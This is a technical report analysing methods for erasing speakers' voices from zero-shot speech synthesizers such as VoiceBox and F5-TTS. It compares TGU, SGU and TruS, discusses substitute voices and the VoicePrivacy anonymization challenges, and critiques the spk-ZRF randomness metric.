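TGU is designed for both independence and diversity. The teacher generated $\bar{x}$ without the erased speaker's audio, so that audio does not help the student predict it. A squared-error loss is lowest when the student predicts the average of the possible targets given its inputs, and here that average is the same whatever voice is in the prompt. A perfectly trained student would therefore treat an erased speaker's prompt as if it were absent. No term in the loss pushes the output away from the erased speaker's voice, so unlikeness is only a side effect, which depends on a random voice rarely resembling any particular person.

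Some information about the erased speaker can also reach the teacher's utterance through the transcript. During training, the transcript's frame-by-frame timing comes from that speaker's recording, so the utterance has a new voice but keeps the speaker's rhythm.

### Results on VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues applied both methods to their VoiceBox with the same ten speakers as in the retraining test, and trained with each method for 145,000 steps. The retained speakers were again LibriSpeech readers who were not in the training data.

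| Model | SIM, erased | SIM, retained | WER, erased | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

TGU moved the erased speakers' similarity score (SIM) 87 percent of the way from its original value to the average for unrelated real speakers, compared with 3 percent for retraining. It affected retained speakers only slightly, and the speech stayed intelligible. SGU suppressed the erased voices almost as well but reduced similarity for retained speakers by about a fifth.

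TGU's scores hardly changed when one or three speakers were erased instead of ten. SGU's score for retained speakers fell as the number of erased speakers rose, from 0.586 with one to 0.566 with three and 0.523 with ten. The drop between three and ten may instead be due to longer training, because the ten-speaker model trained for 145,000 steps and the other two for 10,000.

Both methods also worked on the LibriTTS speaker, whom VoiceBox had not been trained on. SIM fell from 0.678 to 0.157 with SGU and to 0.186 with TGU. At least for one person whose recordings the developer had and could train on, this result contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that these methods cannot handle people outside the training data.

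The 25 listeners also rated how closely the outputs of SGU and TGU resembled the prompts, again from 1 to 5, and compared the outputs' sound quality with the original model's on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Model | Resemblance, erased | Resemblance, retained | Quality, erased | Quality, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.44 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| SGU | 1.45 | 3.12 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| TGU | 1.28 | 4.67 | −0.45 | −0.02 |

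The listeners heard almost no resemblance between TGU's output and the erased speakers. Compared with the original model's speech for those prompts, they rated TGU's about halfway between "no difference" and "slightly worse".

The average SIM doesn't rule out occasional copies, but these ratings limit how common they could be. A SIM of 0.169 could come from a model that copies the target about one time in seven and otherwise sounds like a stranger. The average rating, however, was 1.28. If copies were rated 4.44, as they were for the original model, they could make up at most 8 percent of the clips, even if every other clip got the lowest possible rating of 1. This calculation ignores sampling error, and a rate within that limit could still matter to a persistent user. Reporting the highest SIM scores, or the share above some threshold, would be more informative than reporting the mean.

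Some evidence also suggests that the prompt still affects the output. The erased speakers' SIM of 0.169 is at the upper edge of the middle range for strangers, though this could simply mean that generated audiobook voices are more alike than randomly paired real ones. Kim and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the guidance setting that controls how closely VoiceBox follows its inputs. When they switched guidance off instead of using the usual value of 0.7, SIM for the erased speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265, while SIM for the retained speakers fell from 0.631 to 0.552. They interpret this as increased reliance on the audio prompt, which would be impossible if the model ignored an erased speaker's prompt completely. A direct check would compare these scores with the SIM between each target's prompt and speech that the original model generates with no prompt.

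SIM and the listening test both compare an output with its own prompt, so neither measures independence or diversity. To measure these, Kim and colleagues introduced the randomness score spk-ZRF. They also plotted speaker embeddings for eight erased speakers using t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional vectors to a two-dimensional map. For both SGU and TGU, the outputs for different prompted speakers were mixed together, as expected if the voices were independent of the prompt. But t-SNE distorts distances, and the map could hide a weak pattern. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to guess from the output which of the ten speakers the user had prompted. Accuracy clearly above 10 percent on new clips would show that the voices could still be traced to the prompted speaker.

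Kim and colleagues' 2026 study of successive erasure requests may not independently confirm their 2025 results for TGU. After the first request, they report a SIM of 0.164 for the erased speaker and 0.624 for retained speakers. These figures and both word error rates are identical to the one-speaker results from 2025, so they may describe the same trained model. The SGU results do differ. SIM for retained speakers after one erasure was 0.586 in 2025 and 0.479 in 2026, so SGU's side effects probably vary considerably with the speaker or the training run. The 2025 paper includes a more useful repetition, in which Kim and colleagues trained another VoiceBox on LibriTTS and erased ten speakers from it. TGU lowered SIM for the erased speakers from 0.503 to 0.184. For retained speakers, SIM fell from 0.610 to 0.548, a larger loss than in the main experiment.

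### Results on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues obtained very different results when they rebuilt both methods for F5-TTS using the released code. Their model had been trained on Emilia, a large multilingual speech collection, and they used the English part. They erased ten speakers from it and used LibriSpeech for the retained speakers. The training times are for two GPUs.

| Model | SIM, erased | SIM, retained | WER, erased | Training hours |
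|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36 | – |
| SGU | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70 | 48 |
| TGU | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03 | 430 |

These scores come from a different verification model, ECAPA-TDNN, so a SIM of 0.510 here can't be placed on the scale that Kim and colleagues used, but scores within the table can still be compared. TGU lowered SIM by 0.147 for erased speakers and by 0.129 for retained ones, so it weakened voice copying in general, and only slightly more for the speakers it was supposed to erase. SGU suppressed the erased voices but damaged the retained ones so badly that Lee and colleagues describe it as producing random voices for both groups.

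In the main ten-speaker experiment on VoiceBox, TGU had better SIM and WER scores than SGU for both groups. On F5-TTS, SGU separated the two groups more clearly, with a SIM gap of 0.184 compared with 0.039 for TGU, but the resulting synthesizer would not be useful in practice.

The disagreement has several possible causes, and the published figures are not enough to tell them apart. TGU depends on the teacher's ability to produce good, varied speech with no prompt, and F5-TTS may be worse at this than VoiceBox. Emilia's recordings also differ from the audiobooks behind the VoiceBox results. Or the settings that suited VoiceBox may have been wrong for F5-TTS, since a method often needs new tuning for a new model. Lee and colleagues were testing SGU and TGU as baselines for their own method, and researchers usually put less effort into tuning baselines. The baselines that Kim and colleagues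 beat in 2025 may have been poorly tuned for the same reason.

The VoiceBox results show that a developer can get a zero-shot synthesizer to answer erased speakers in voices that, on average, sound little like them, with little damage to other speakers, but they don't show that TGU will do this for other synthesizers. The version that Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted to StyleTTS2, with retained speakers' voices as targets, also separated erased from retained speakers only partly. The only finding VoiceBox and F5-TTS share is that SGU harms retained speakers more than TGU does. The failure on F5-TTS is evidence against the training method more than against the criterion, because a model that still copies the speakers it was meant to erase, with a SIM of 0.510, is not producing random voices.

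### Hitting the voice by chance

Even a perfect random-voice model could sometimes produce the erased speaker's voice by accident. If each call has a probability $p$ of giving a voice close enough to pass for the target, the probability of at least one hit in $n$ independent calls is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose that $p$ is 1 percent. Over 100 calls, the probability of a hit is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, and it passes 50 percent at 69 calls. The user would not have to listen to the clips, since a verification model could pick the one closest to a real recording of the target. The true value of $p$ depends on how strict the match has to be and how common the voice is. A voice like a typical audiobook reader's would come up more often in VoiceBox's output than one with a rare accent.

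The original model already carries this risk. A user can give it text without a voice prompt, receive random voices from the same distribution, and have the same 63 percent chance of a match after 100 calls. The erased speaker's recording therefore gives the user no advantage, as independence requires.

But the reply works only if the two rates are equal. An auditor could check this by counting matches with the target's prompt and with no prompt. If the prompt raised the rate from 1 to 2 percent, the model would sometimes be copying the target and not just matching the voice by chance. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes a few thousand calls.

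Equal rates also fall short of what a speaker may want. Kim and colleagues write that a provider should ensure that the voices of people who opt out cannot be regenerated "under any circumstances", and no method that samples freely from a wide range of voices can promise that. A developer could get closer by discarding, before training, any of the teacher's utterances that resemble an erased speaker. The filter would have to reject voices close to any erased speaker, whatever the prompt, to keep the output voice independent of the prompted speaker. If it removed only voices similar to the speaker in the current prompt, speaker A's prompts would never produce a voice like A's while speaker B's sometimes would, which would be a clue to who was prompted. The developer would then need to keep a voice sample or embedding of everyone who had asked for erasure, and would have to apply the same filter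 to speech generated without a prompt.

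## Substituting a fixed voice or refusing to speak

With a fixed substitute voice, the answer to an erased speaker's prompt no longer depends on chance. The developer chooses a voice $v$ in advance, checks that it does not resemble any erased speaker, and trains the model to use it for all of their prompts:

$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=v} \quad \text{for all } f \in F$$

This is a shared substitute. A developer could instead give each erased speaker a personal substitute $v(f)$, move each voice partway toward an average voice, or have the model produce no usable speech.

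A substitute voice shared by all erased speakers has unlikeness and independence, but a separate substitute for each speaker has only unlikeness. Refusing to speak trivially has unlikeness and independence. None of these options has diversity, but an output can be untraceable without it.

The partial shift is harder to judge. Let $e(f)$ be the erased speaker's embedding and $\bar{e}$ the average over many speakers. In an idealized version, the output voice is

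$$(1-\beta)\,e(f) + \beta\,\bar{e}$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1. The outputs for two erased speakers then differ by $(1-\beta)\,(e(f) - e(f'))$. A larger $\beta$ makes the voices less like their targets and more like each other. But independence holds only at $\beta = 1$, where everyone gets the average voice and the shift has become a shared substitute. Below that, the shift only compresses the differences between speakers, and software may be able to stretch them out again.

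The same choice arises for generated images. *ROVER* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two goals for erasing several people from a generative model: the erasures must not interfere with each other, and attacks must not bring an identity back. A model could meet both by giving all erased people the same face or by giving each a different new one.

### Advantages and risks of a shared voice

Kim and colleagues rejected any fixed style without testing a shared substitute, but a shared substitute is easier to audit than random voices. An auditor who knows the substitute can check the model one clip at a time, because every output for an erased speaker should match a reference recording of $v$. If the model copies the erased speaker in one call out of ten, that clip will stand out. With random voices, almost any unfamiliar voice is correct, so the auditor needs many clips and a statistical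 test.

A fixed voice is also more predictable for the user. If a service generates an audiobook one sentence at a time, a model that draws a new voice on every call would change the narrator after every sentence.

With a fixed substitute voice, the developer can also ask the voice's owner for permission. A model that answers in random voices will sometimes sound like a real person who never agreed to it, and nobody can predict who. A voice actor can agree to be the substitute, but should first be told that their voice would speak whatever text users had wanted to hear from someone else, possibly including attempts at fraud. An artificial voice avoids this problem, but it may still resemble a real person, and every blocked request would then be answered in a voice like theirs.

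A fixed voice $v$ also concentrates chance resemblance on a few erased speakers, while random voices spread it across all of them. Suppose 1 percent of people have a voice close enough to $v$ to pass for it. Among 1,000 erased speakers, about ten would then resemble the output on every call, and the other 990 never would. With random voices and the same 1 percent chance of a match, each of the 1,000 would resemble the output in about one call out of a hundred.

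The developer can find those ten people by comparing $v$ with the erased speakers' recordings, and can give them a second substitute. This makes the output less independent of the prompt speaker, because anyone who hears the second voice knows that the prompt came from one of ten people. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a voice unlike all the erased speakers, but that becomes harder as the list grows, and new requests will arrive after the choice is made.

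The main drawback is still that anyone who recognizes the substitute voice can tell that the service blocked a request. A service could reduce this risk by also offering that voice to all users as an ordinary option. A third party who heard it in a clip would then be unable to tell whether anyone had tried to imitate an erased speaker, although the user who supplied the prompt would still notice the substitution.

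### The same choice in voice anonymization

Researchers in speaker anonymization have faced the same choice. Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy Challenge has run competitions between their systems. Each system must replace the speaker's voice with that of a "pseudo-speaker", who may be artificial, while keeping the words.

*The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2022) required all of a speaker's test recordings to have the same substitute voice, or pseudo-speaker, and different speakers to have different ones. The rule was designed for conversations between several people, where listeners must be able to tell the voices apart and a voice should not change partway through.

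The organizers dropped this requirement two years later. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) requires a system to choose the pseudo-speaker for each utterance independently of all other utterances and without speaker labels, which excludes personal substitutes. A system may use a single pseudo-speaker for everyone. If it picks voices at random instead, it must draw new random numbers for each utterance. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) keeps the independence rule for the current edition.

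The change had more to do with how the recordings would be used than with privacy. The 2024 edition was about automatic recognition of words and emotions, which does not require distinct voices. Personal substitutes could still be useful in a synthesizer, for example when a user making a radio play has unknowingly prompted several characters with erased voices. With a shared substitute, those characters would all sound the same. A service could instead assign substitutes separately for each project, which would keep the characters distinct without giving any speaker a permanent pseudonym.

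The challenge measures how well an attacker can link disguised recordings to the people who made them. In the 2024 edition, the attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker has several recordings of each candidate speaker, as well as the anonymization system itself, and uses the system to disguise the recordings.
2. The attacker disguises another 104,014 utterances from 921 speakers in the same way and trains a speaker verification model on the results. The model can therefore learn to use any trace of the speaker that survives this particular disguise.
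3. The model compares the disguised test recordings with the disguised recordings of the candidates, in 997 pairs from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers.

The result is an equal error rate, where 50 percent means the attacker is guessing. A test like this would suit the partial shift, because a verification model trained on shifted voices could learn to detect the compressed differences between speakers.

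The 2022 version of the test would be too lenient for a synthesizer that gives each user a personal substitute voice, because the synthesizer would reveal which voice each user had. The test was designed for an attacker who did not know each user's pseudo-speaker and so disguised the candidates' recordings with different pseudo-speakers.

### What the anonymization results suggest

The 2024 competition drew 36 systems from 13 teams. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report an equal error rate of 4.6 percent for undisguised speech. Six systems reached at least 40 percent, though two of them broke the challenge rules.

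The best system reached an error rate of 49.5 percent, which is almost perfect anonymity. It transcribed each recording and had a synthesizer read out the text, so almost nothing except the words could pass through. Another team's system also used a transcript but added information about the original pitch, and it reached 46.3 percent. Some systems did much worse. They rebuilt each recording from similar-sounding pieces of another speaker's speech, and although that speaker was chosen at random, their error rates were typically no higher than 10 percent.

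How much of the original recording carries over into the output therefore seems to matter more than whether the new voice is fixed or random. An erased voice can enter a synthesizer only through the prompt, so if the model ignores the prompt, a shared substitute should hide the speaker as well as random voices would.

However, a program that recognizes four emotions was right only 30.6 percent of the time on the best system's output, compared with 71 percent on the original speech and 25 percent for guessing. A synthesizer that ignores an erased speaker's prompt would similarly lose the emotion and speaking style in it, which the user may have wanted.

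One pair of systems suggests that diversity can still help when independence is imperfect. Both built the new voice by mixing an average voice $\bar{s}$ with a random one $\hat{s}$:

$$s_{\text{anon}} = \alpha\,\bar{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{s}$$

The equal error rate was about 37 percent with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 40.4 percent with $\alpha = 0.8$. Neither component is the original speaker's voice, so the attacker must have used traces of the speaker elsewhere in the recording. The added randomness at $\alpha = 0.8$ probably made those traces harder to match. The evidence is weak because the team did not prepare the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have inflated both scores.

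Some systems choose a new voice because it is unlike the original. One baseline in the competition averaged 100 voices picked at random from the 200 most distant from the speaker's own. This makes the substitute less like the speaker, but the choice of voice is no longer independent of who the speaker is. If a synthesizer always replaced a deep voice with a high one, the substitute would reveal something about the target.

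These error rates also depend on the attacker, and attackers are improving. For the 2026 edition, Miao and colleagues trained the attacker's model on about 9,000 hours of converted speech before adapting it to each system. *LiveAnon* (2026) reports its results under the 2024 and 2026 attackers separately because the scores are not comparable. It gives every recording the same substitute voice by prompting a speech model with the same three-second clip of one speaker, so a shared voice may not require special training.

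### Moving the voice part of the way

Lee and colleagues developed TruS, a method that weakens the copy of a voice while the synthesizer is running, without retraining it. TruS is the closest published example of a partial shift. They distinguish it from anonymization, which replaces one identity with another, and say they aim to prohibit an identity altogether. But TruS still produces speech for every prompt, so in practice it also substitutes a voice.

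F5-TTS, the synthesizer they used, processes speech in a stack of blocks and repeats the whole process at each generation step. The numbers that a block computes along the way are its activations. TruS changes them as follows:

1. Before any requests arrive, the developer runs the model on one recording from each of 30 retained speakers and averages their activations for every block and step. Call this average $P$.
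2. When the prompt comes from an erased speaker, TruS takes the corresponding activations $X$, subtracts the average, and scales the difference to length 1. The result is a direction that sets this speaker apart:

$$S = \frac{X - P}{\|X - P\|}$$

3. During generation, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

$$\bar{X} = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S, \qquad \alpha = 1.2$$

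Setting $\alpha = 1$ would remove the component along $S$. TruS uses 1.2, which reverses the component and leaves it at $-0.2$ times its original size. TruS makes this change only in blocks where the speaker's activations differ enough from the average, and only at steps where their similarity to the average is lower than usual.

TruS needs only one recording of the erased speaker, while TGU took 430 hours of training on the same synthesizer. Retained speakers are unaffected as long as the system can recognize when to switch TruS on. Lee and colleagues tested it on ten speakers from the training data and ten from outside it.

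| Erased speakers | SIM before | SIM after | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Unseen | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03 | 3.26 |

Similarity fell by 0.180 both for speakers in the model's training data and for unseen speakers, so TruS worked equally well on both groups. Speech stayed as intelligible as before for seen speakers, while word errors for unseen speakers rose by more than half but remained low.

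TruS also preserved emotion. On a set of emotional recordings, the measured similarity between the prompt's emotion and the output's fell only from 0.732 to 0.723. SIM fell from 0.217 to 0.131 on those recordings, but even the original model had hardly copied the voices.

Whether a SIM of 0.477 counts as erasure depends on what strangers would score. The average of 0.09 for different speakers does not apply to this verification model, but SGU's score of 0.106 on the same seen speakers offers a rough substitute, since Lee and colleagues describe its output as random voices. If strangers score about 0.106, TruS moved the voice a third of the way from a copy to a stranger:

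$$\frac{0.657 - 0.477}{0.657 - 0.106} \approx 0.33$$

TruS's partial shift in voice might be enough to stop most impersonation, because a moderate drop in similarity could in many cases change whether a listener or a verification system judges two voices to match. An average SIM cannot show whether this happens. More useful figures would be how often a verification system still accepts the output as the target and how often people who know the speaker recognize the voice. Lee and colleagues used only automatic measures and did not report an acceptance rate.

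The effect also depends on the settings. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 10 or 50 retained speakers instead of 30, SIM for seen speakers was 0.535 or 0.525, which undoes about a third of the reduction. They compared these settings on the same speakers as in the main results, so the effect on new speakers may be smaller. Applying the change in every block lowered SIM only slightly further, to 0.462, and increased word errors. The voice must therefore reach the output in some way that this kind of steering does not block.

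On current evidence, TruS makes copies of a voice worse without erasing it. It could still serve as a quick measure while a developer prepares a stronger one, especially for people outside the training data.

### Low similarity from broken speech

A model can also avoid copying a voice by failing to speak properly. Kim and colleagues tested two baselines that train the model away from its old behavior without giving it a new target, and found that one had learned to produce noise.

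The negative gradient method is gradient ascent, which Cheng and Amiri also tried on their classifier. It trains the model to do worse on recordings of the erased speakers. The other method, which led to the noise, compares the new model with the original using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It keeps the models close for retained speakers and pushes them apart for erased ones:

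$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \lambda\,KL\big(\theta(x^r,y)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^r,y)\big) - (1-\lambda)\,KL\big(\theta(x^f,y)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^f,y)\big)$$

Kim and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$. The loss subtracts a divergence that has no upper limit, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making its output for erased speakers ever more different from the original. The formula doesn't restrict this difference to the voice, so garbled words or static also lower the loss.

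| Model | SIM, erased | WER, erased | SIM, retained | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 5.0 | 0.437 | 6.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 47.2 | 0.408 | 5.2 |

The KL model scores almost as well as TGU on SIM for the erased speakers alone, but unlike TGU's, its speech became unintelligible. Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to the way the original model's training entangles a speaker's style with the words.

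Both methods also degraded the synthesized voices of retained speakers. The negative gradient model lost much of its ability to copy anyone, but its output for erased speakers still resembled them far more than a stranger's voice would.

Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and used the lowest for both methods. An even lower rate might have done less damage, but it would not have given the model a better target.

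The KL model's output was not a proper refusal either. A silent model would have a word error rate of 100 percent because every word would be missing. The KL model's rate was 47.2 percent, so the recognizer still got at least half of the words right on average. A user would hear damaged speech and might reasonably conclude that the service was faulty.

Speaker similarity and word error rate can't evaluate a deliberate refusal. A verification model will compute an embedding for silence, but that embedding doesn't represent a voice, and a word error rate of 100 percent would be the correct result. Refusal also fails the task as Kim and colleagues define it, because their formula requires the model to speak the text in another voice. A suitable test would count how often the system refuses erased speakers' prompts and how often it wrongly refuses other speakers' prompts.

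### When a refusal is the better answer

For a user with a legitimate purpose, a message that the voice is unavailable is often more helpful than a substitute voice. Suppose a publisher has permission to use a narrator's voice, and the narrator later asks the service to erase it. If the service switches to a substitute without saying so, the publisher may release a recording in the wrong voice or spend hours looking for a technical fault.

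An explicit refusal also makes mistakes easier to notice. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could restrict the service for others who sound similar. Someone wrongly refused can complain and ask for a correction, whereas someone who hears a substitute voice may just think that the synthesizer is bad at imitating them. An erased speaker who changes their mind, perhaps because an illness is taking away their voice, would also learn from the refusal that the block is still in place.

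Refusal is a poor choice when speech is needed immediately. A person who relies on a synthesizer to talk needs some voice in the middle of a conversation, even if the system has wrongly blocked theirs. A shared substitute voice with a visible notice would serve them better and also give the publisher the information it needs.

A malicious user who gets an explicit refusal can keep altering the recording until the refusals stop, without listening to any output. A substitute voice makes this only slightly harder, because the user can run a speaker verification model to check automatically whether the output matches the target. Either response also reveals something about who has asked for erasure.

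A refusal message usually depends on software around the synthesizer, so it works best when the company runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the model can leave that software out. TruS has the same weakness because it doesn't change the weights. If the developer plans to release the model, the replacement behavior has to be in the weights, and a shared substitute voice is easier to train and check than silence or a random voice.

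## What the speaker randomness score measures

Speaker similarity (SIM) can show that an output is unlike the erased speaker, but not whether the replacement voices vary or whether someone could trace them back to the prompt. Kim and colleagues introduced speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF) to measure this, and Lee and colleagues later used it on F5-TTS. In the original description, a score near 1 indicates voices almost as random as those VoiceBox produces without a prompt, while a score near 0 indicates a pattern that makes the erased speaker easier to trace.

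### The original score for classifiers

The idea comes from *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022), which studied classifiers. Its erasure method trains a student model with two teachers. The student learns to match the original model on retained data and an untrained, randomly initialized network on the data it should forget. The Zero Retrain Forgetting score (ZRF) measures how closely the finished student matches the untrained network on the forget set. A developer can compute it without training a new model from scratch for comparison.

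For an input $x$, let $M(x)$ be the erased model's probabilities for the possible classes and $T_d(x)$ those of the untrained network. The score compares them using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(P\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(Q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. ZRF averages it over the $n_f$ examples in the forget set and subtracts the result from 1:

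$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} \mathrm{JSD}\big(M(x_i),\,T_d(x_i)\big)$$

For a classifier, this is a reasonable way to measure ignorance. Each number in $M(x)$ is the probability of a particular class, and an untrained network assigns these probabilities without having learned anything about what the picture shows. Chundawat and colleagues considered the ideal score to be whatever a retrained model would get, rather than 1. They also warned that a model can reveal which items it was supposed to forget by being consistently and extremely wrong about exactly those items, which they call the Streisand effect.

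In their main image experiments, they sorted pictures into 20 broad classes and erased one subclass at a time, such as rockets from a class of vehicles. Before erasure, the models correctly classified 77 to 98 percent of the pictures in these subclasses, yet their ZRF scores were already 0.84 to 0.93. Erasure raised the scores to 0.98 or 0.99.

The starting scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 90 percent and spreads the rest evenly, while the untrained network gives all 20 classes the same probability, the formula gives a score of 0.57 with natural logarithms, or 0.38 with base 2. The published figures may therefore come from a different calculation. A ZRF score of 0.9 alone does not show that a model has forgotten anything.

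### From classes to voices

An untrained synthesizer would be a poor standard for erasing a voice, because it would produce noise instead of speech in a random voice. Kim and colleagues replaced it with the original VoiceBox running without a prompt. For each pair of a test prompt $x_i$ and a text $y_i$, the calculation has these steps:

1. The erased model speaks the text with the prompt.
2. The original model speaks the same text without a prompt, and therefore in a random voice.
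3. A speaker verification model, WavLM-TDCNN in their experiments, computes an embedding of each clip. Call them $a_i$ and $b_i$.
4. A softmax function converts each embedding into positive numbers that sum to 1. For coordinate $k$ of an embedding $e$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(e)_k = \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two resulting lists.
6. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all $n$ pairs:

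$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(a_i),\,\mathrm{softmax}(b_i)\big)$$

The analogy with a classifier fails at step 4. Training on labels makes a classifier's $k$-th number the probability of class $k$. The $k$-th coordinate of a speaker embedding is a position along an axis that the verification model happened to learn during training. It does not stand for a person, so applying a softmax does not turn it into the probability of any speaker.

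Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged but changes the divergence. For example, the two-dimensional embeddings $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ have a divergence of 0.47 in base 2. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, the angle between them is still 90 degrees, but the divergence falls to 0.20.

The score also depends on the length of the embeddings, which SIM ignores. Speaker verification programs often scale every embedding to length 1. With 256 coordinates, for example, a typical coordinate would then be about 0.06, and the softmax would turn all of them into numbers close to $1/256$. Two clips of the same person with a SIM of 0.66 would score about 0.9997, and clips of two strangers with a SIM of 0.09 would score about 0.9991. The published scores lie between 0.81 and 0.96, so the embeddings used were almost certainly longer than 1. But if the lengths vary from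 clip to clip, for instance with recording quality, they will affect the score even when the voice stays the same.

The score's scale depends on the base of the logarithm, which the published formulas do not specify. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, which is 1 in base 2 and 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the lowest possible score is 0 in base 2 and 0.307 in natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues describe TGU's rise from 0.846 to 0.871 as a 2.95 percent increase in randomness, but if they used natural logarithms, the increase would be 4.6 percent in base 2.

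Comparing the average divergences, which are 1 minus the scores, avoids this problem because changing the base multiplies them all by the same factor. TGU lowered the average divergence by 16 percent, from 0.154 to 0.129.

### An example with two voices

An example invented for this report shows what the score rewards. Suppose that only two voices exist. After softmax, voice A is $(0.8, 0.2)$ and voice B is $(0.2, 0.8)$. Without a prompt, the original model picks each voice with equal probability. Anna, who has voice A, and Ben, who has voice B, have both asked for erasure. The test uses equally many prompts from each.

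The divergence between A and B is 0.278 in base 2, and the divergence between a voice and itself is 0. A model that ignores the prompt and picks A or B at random matches the original model's voice half the time, so its average divergence is 0.139 and its score is 0.861. The table compares this model with four others.

| Answer to an erased speaker's prompt | spk-ZRF, base 2 |
|---|---|
| A or B at random | 0.861 |
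| Always A | 0.861 |
| The speaker's own voice | 0.861 |
| The other erased speaker's voice | 0.861 |
| Always the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.927 |

A model that copies Anna and Ben perfectly gets the same score as one that picks a voice at random. A model that always swaps their voices also gets this score, although anyone who knows about the swap can tell from the output whose voice was in the prompt. The swap resembles the pitch shift that worried Kim and colleagues, because a user can reverse it. A model with only one voice gets the highest score.

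The reason is that the comparison voice comes from fresh noise and has nothing to do with the prompt. (The published formula does not state whether the two generations share their starting noise. The argument here assumes that they do not.) For any voice $v$, let $g(v)$ be its average divergence from the original model's prompt-free voices. The expected score is then

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[g(A)\big]$$

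where $A$ is the output voice over all the prompts in the test. Only the mix of output voices matters. Which prompt produced which voice never enters the calculation, so the score cannot measure independence. It can't measure unlikeness either, since it never compares the output with the erased speaker.

### Why an average voice beats a random one

The midpoint's high score was not an accident of the numbers. Let $A$ be the softmax distribution of a random output, $B$ that of an independent prompt-free voice, and $\bar{A}$ the average of all possible outputs. The KL divergence is convex in its two arguments taken together. In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average $m$ changes linearly with the first argument, so the whole expression is convex in that argument. By Jensen's inequality, the following holds for any fixed voice $b$:

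$$\mathrm{JSD}(\bar{A},\,b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathrm{JSD}(A,\,b)\big]$$

Averaging both sides over the prompt-free voices gives

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathrm{JSD}(\bar{A},\,B)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{A,B}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(A,\,B)\big]$$

The left side is the average divergence of a model that always outputs $\bar{A}$, and the right side is the average divergence of the random model. The constant model therefore scores at least as high as the random model for any number of voices and any logarithm base.

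The argument holds even if no real voice has the embedding $\bar{A}$, as in the example, where only voices A and B exist and no synthesizer could produce the midpoint. The random model's average divergence is the average of $g(v)$ over all its voices, so at least one of those voices must have a $g(v)$ no higher than that average. If a developer finds the voice with the lowest $g(v)$ that the random model can produce and uses it every time, the score will stay the same or rise. The same reasoning holds if the embedding of a fixed voice varies a little from clip to clip.

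An approximation shows how diversity enters the score. When two distributions are fairly similar, the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves much like a squared distance. For independent points $A$ and $B$ with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A-B\|^2 = \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(A)$, the spread of the erased model's output voices, increases the divergence and so lowers the score, even though the score is supposed to reward this diversity. The average divergence would be $2\,\mathrm{Var}(B)$ if the erased model perfectly reproduced the original's range of prompt-free voices, but only $\mathrm{Var}(B)$ if it always used the average voice. The two-voice example fits this well, with divergences of 0.139 and 0.073 respectively.

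A perfect random-voice model's score would therefore depend on how much the prompt-free voices differ from each other, and would not be 1. A researcher could find this score by running the original model twice on each text, without a prompt and with new noise each time. The published results on both synthesizers don't include this baseline, so nobody can tell whether 0.871 is slightly too low, right or too high for a random model.

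### The published scores

The table gives the scores for the erasure methods and the unmodified models, with SIM for comparison. Scores can't be compared between the two synthesizers, because each is scored against the prompt-free speech of its own original model.

| Model | spk-ZRF, erased | spk-ZRF, retained | SIM, erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VoiceBox** | | | |
| Original | 0.846 | 0.857 | 0.708 |
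| Negative gradient | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.402 |
| KL divergence | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.179 |
| SGU | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.194 |
| TGU | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.169 |
| **F5-TTS** | | | |
| Original | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.657 |
| TruS | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.477 |
| TGU | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.510 |
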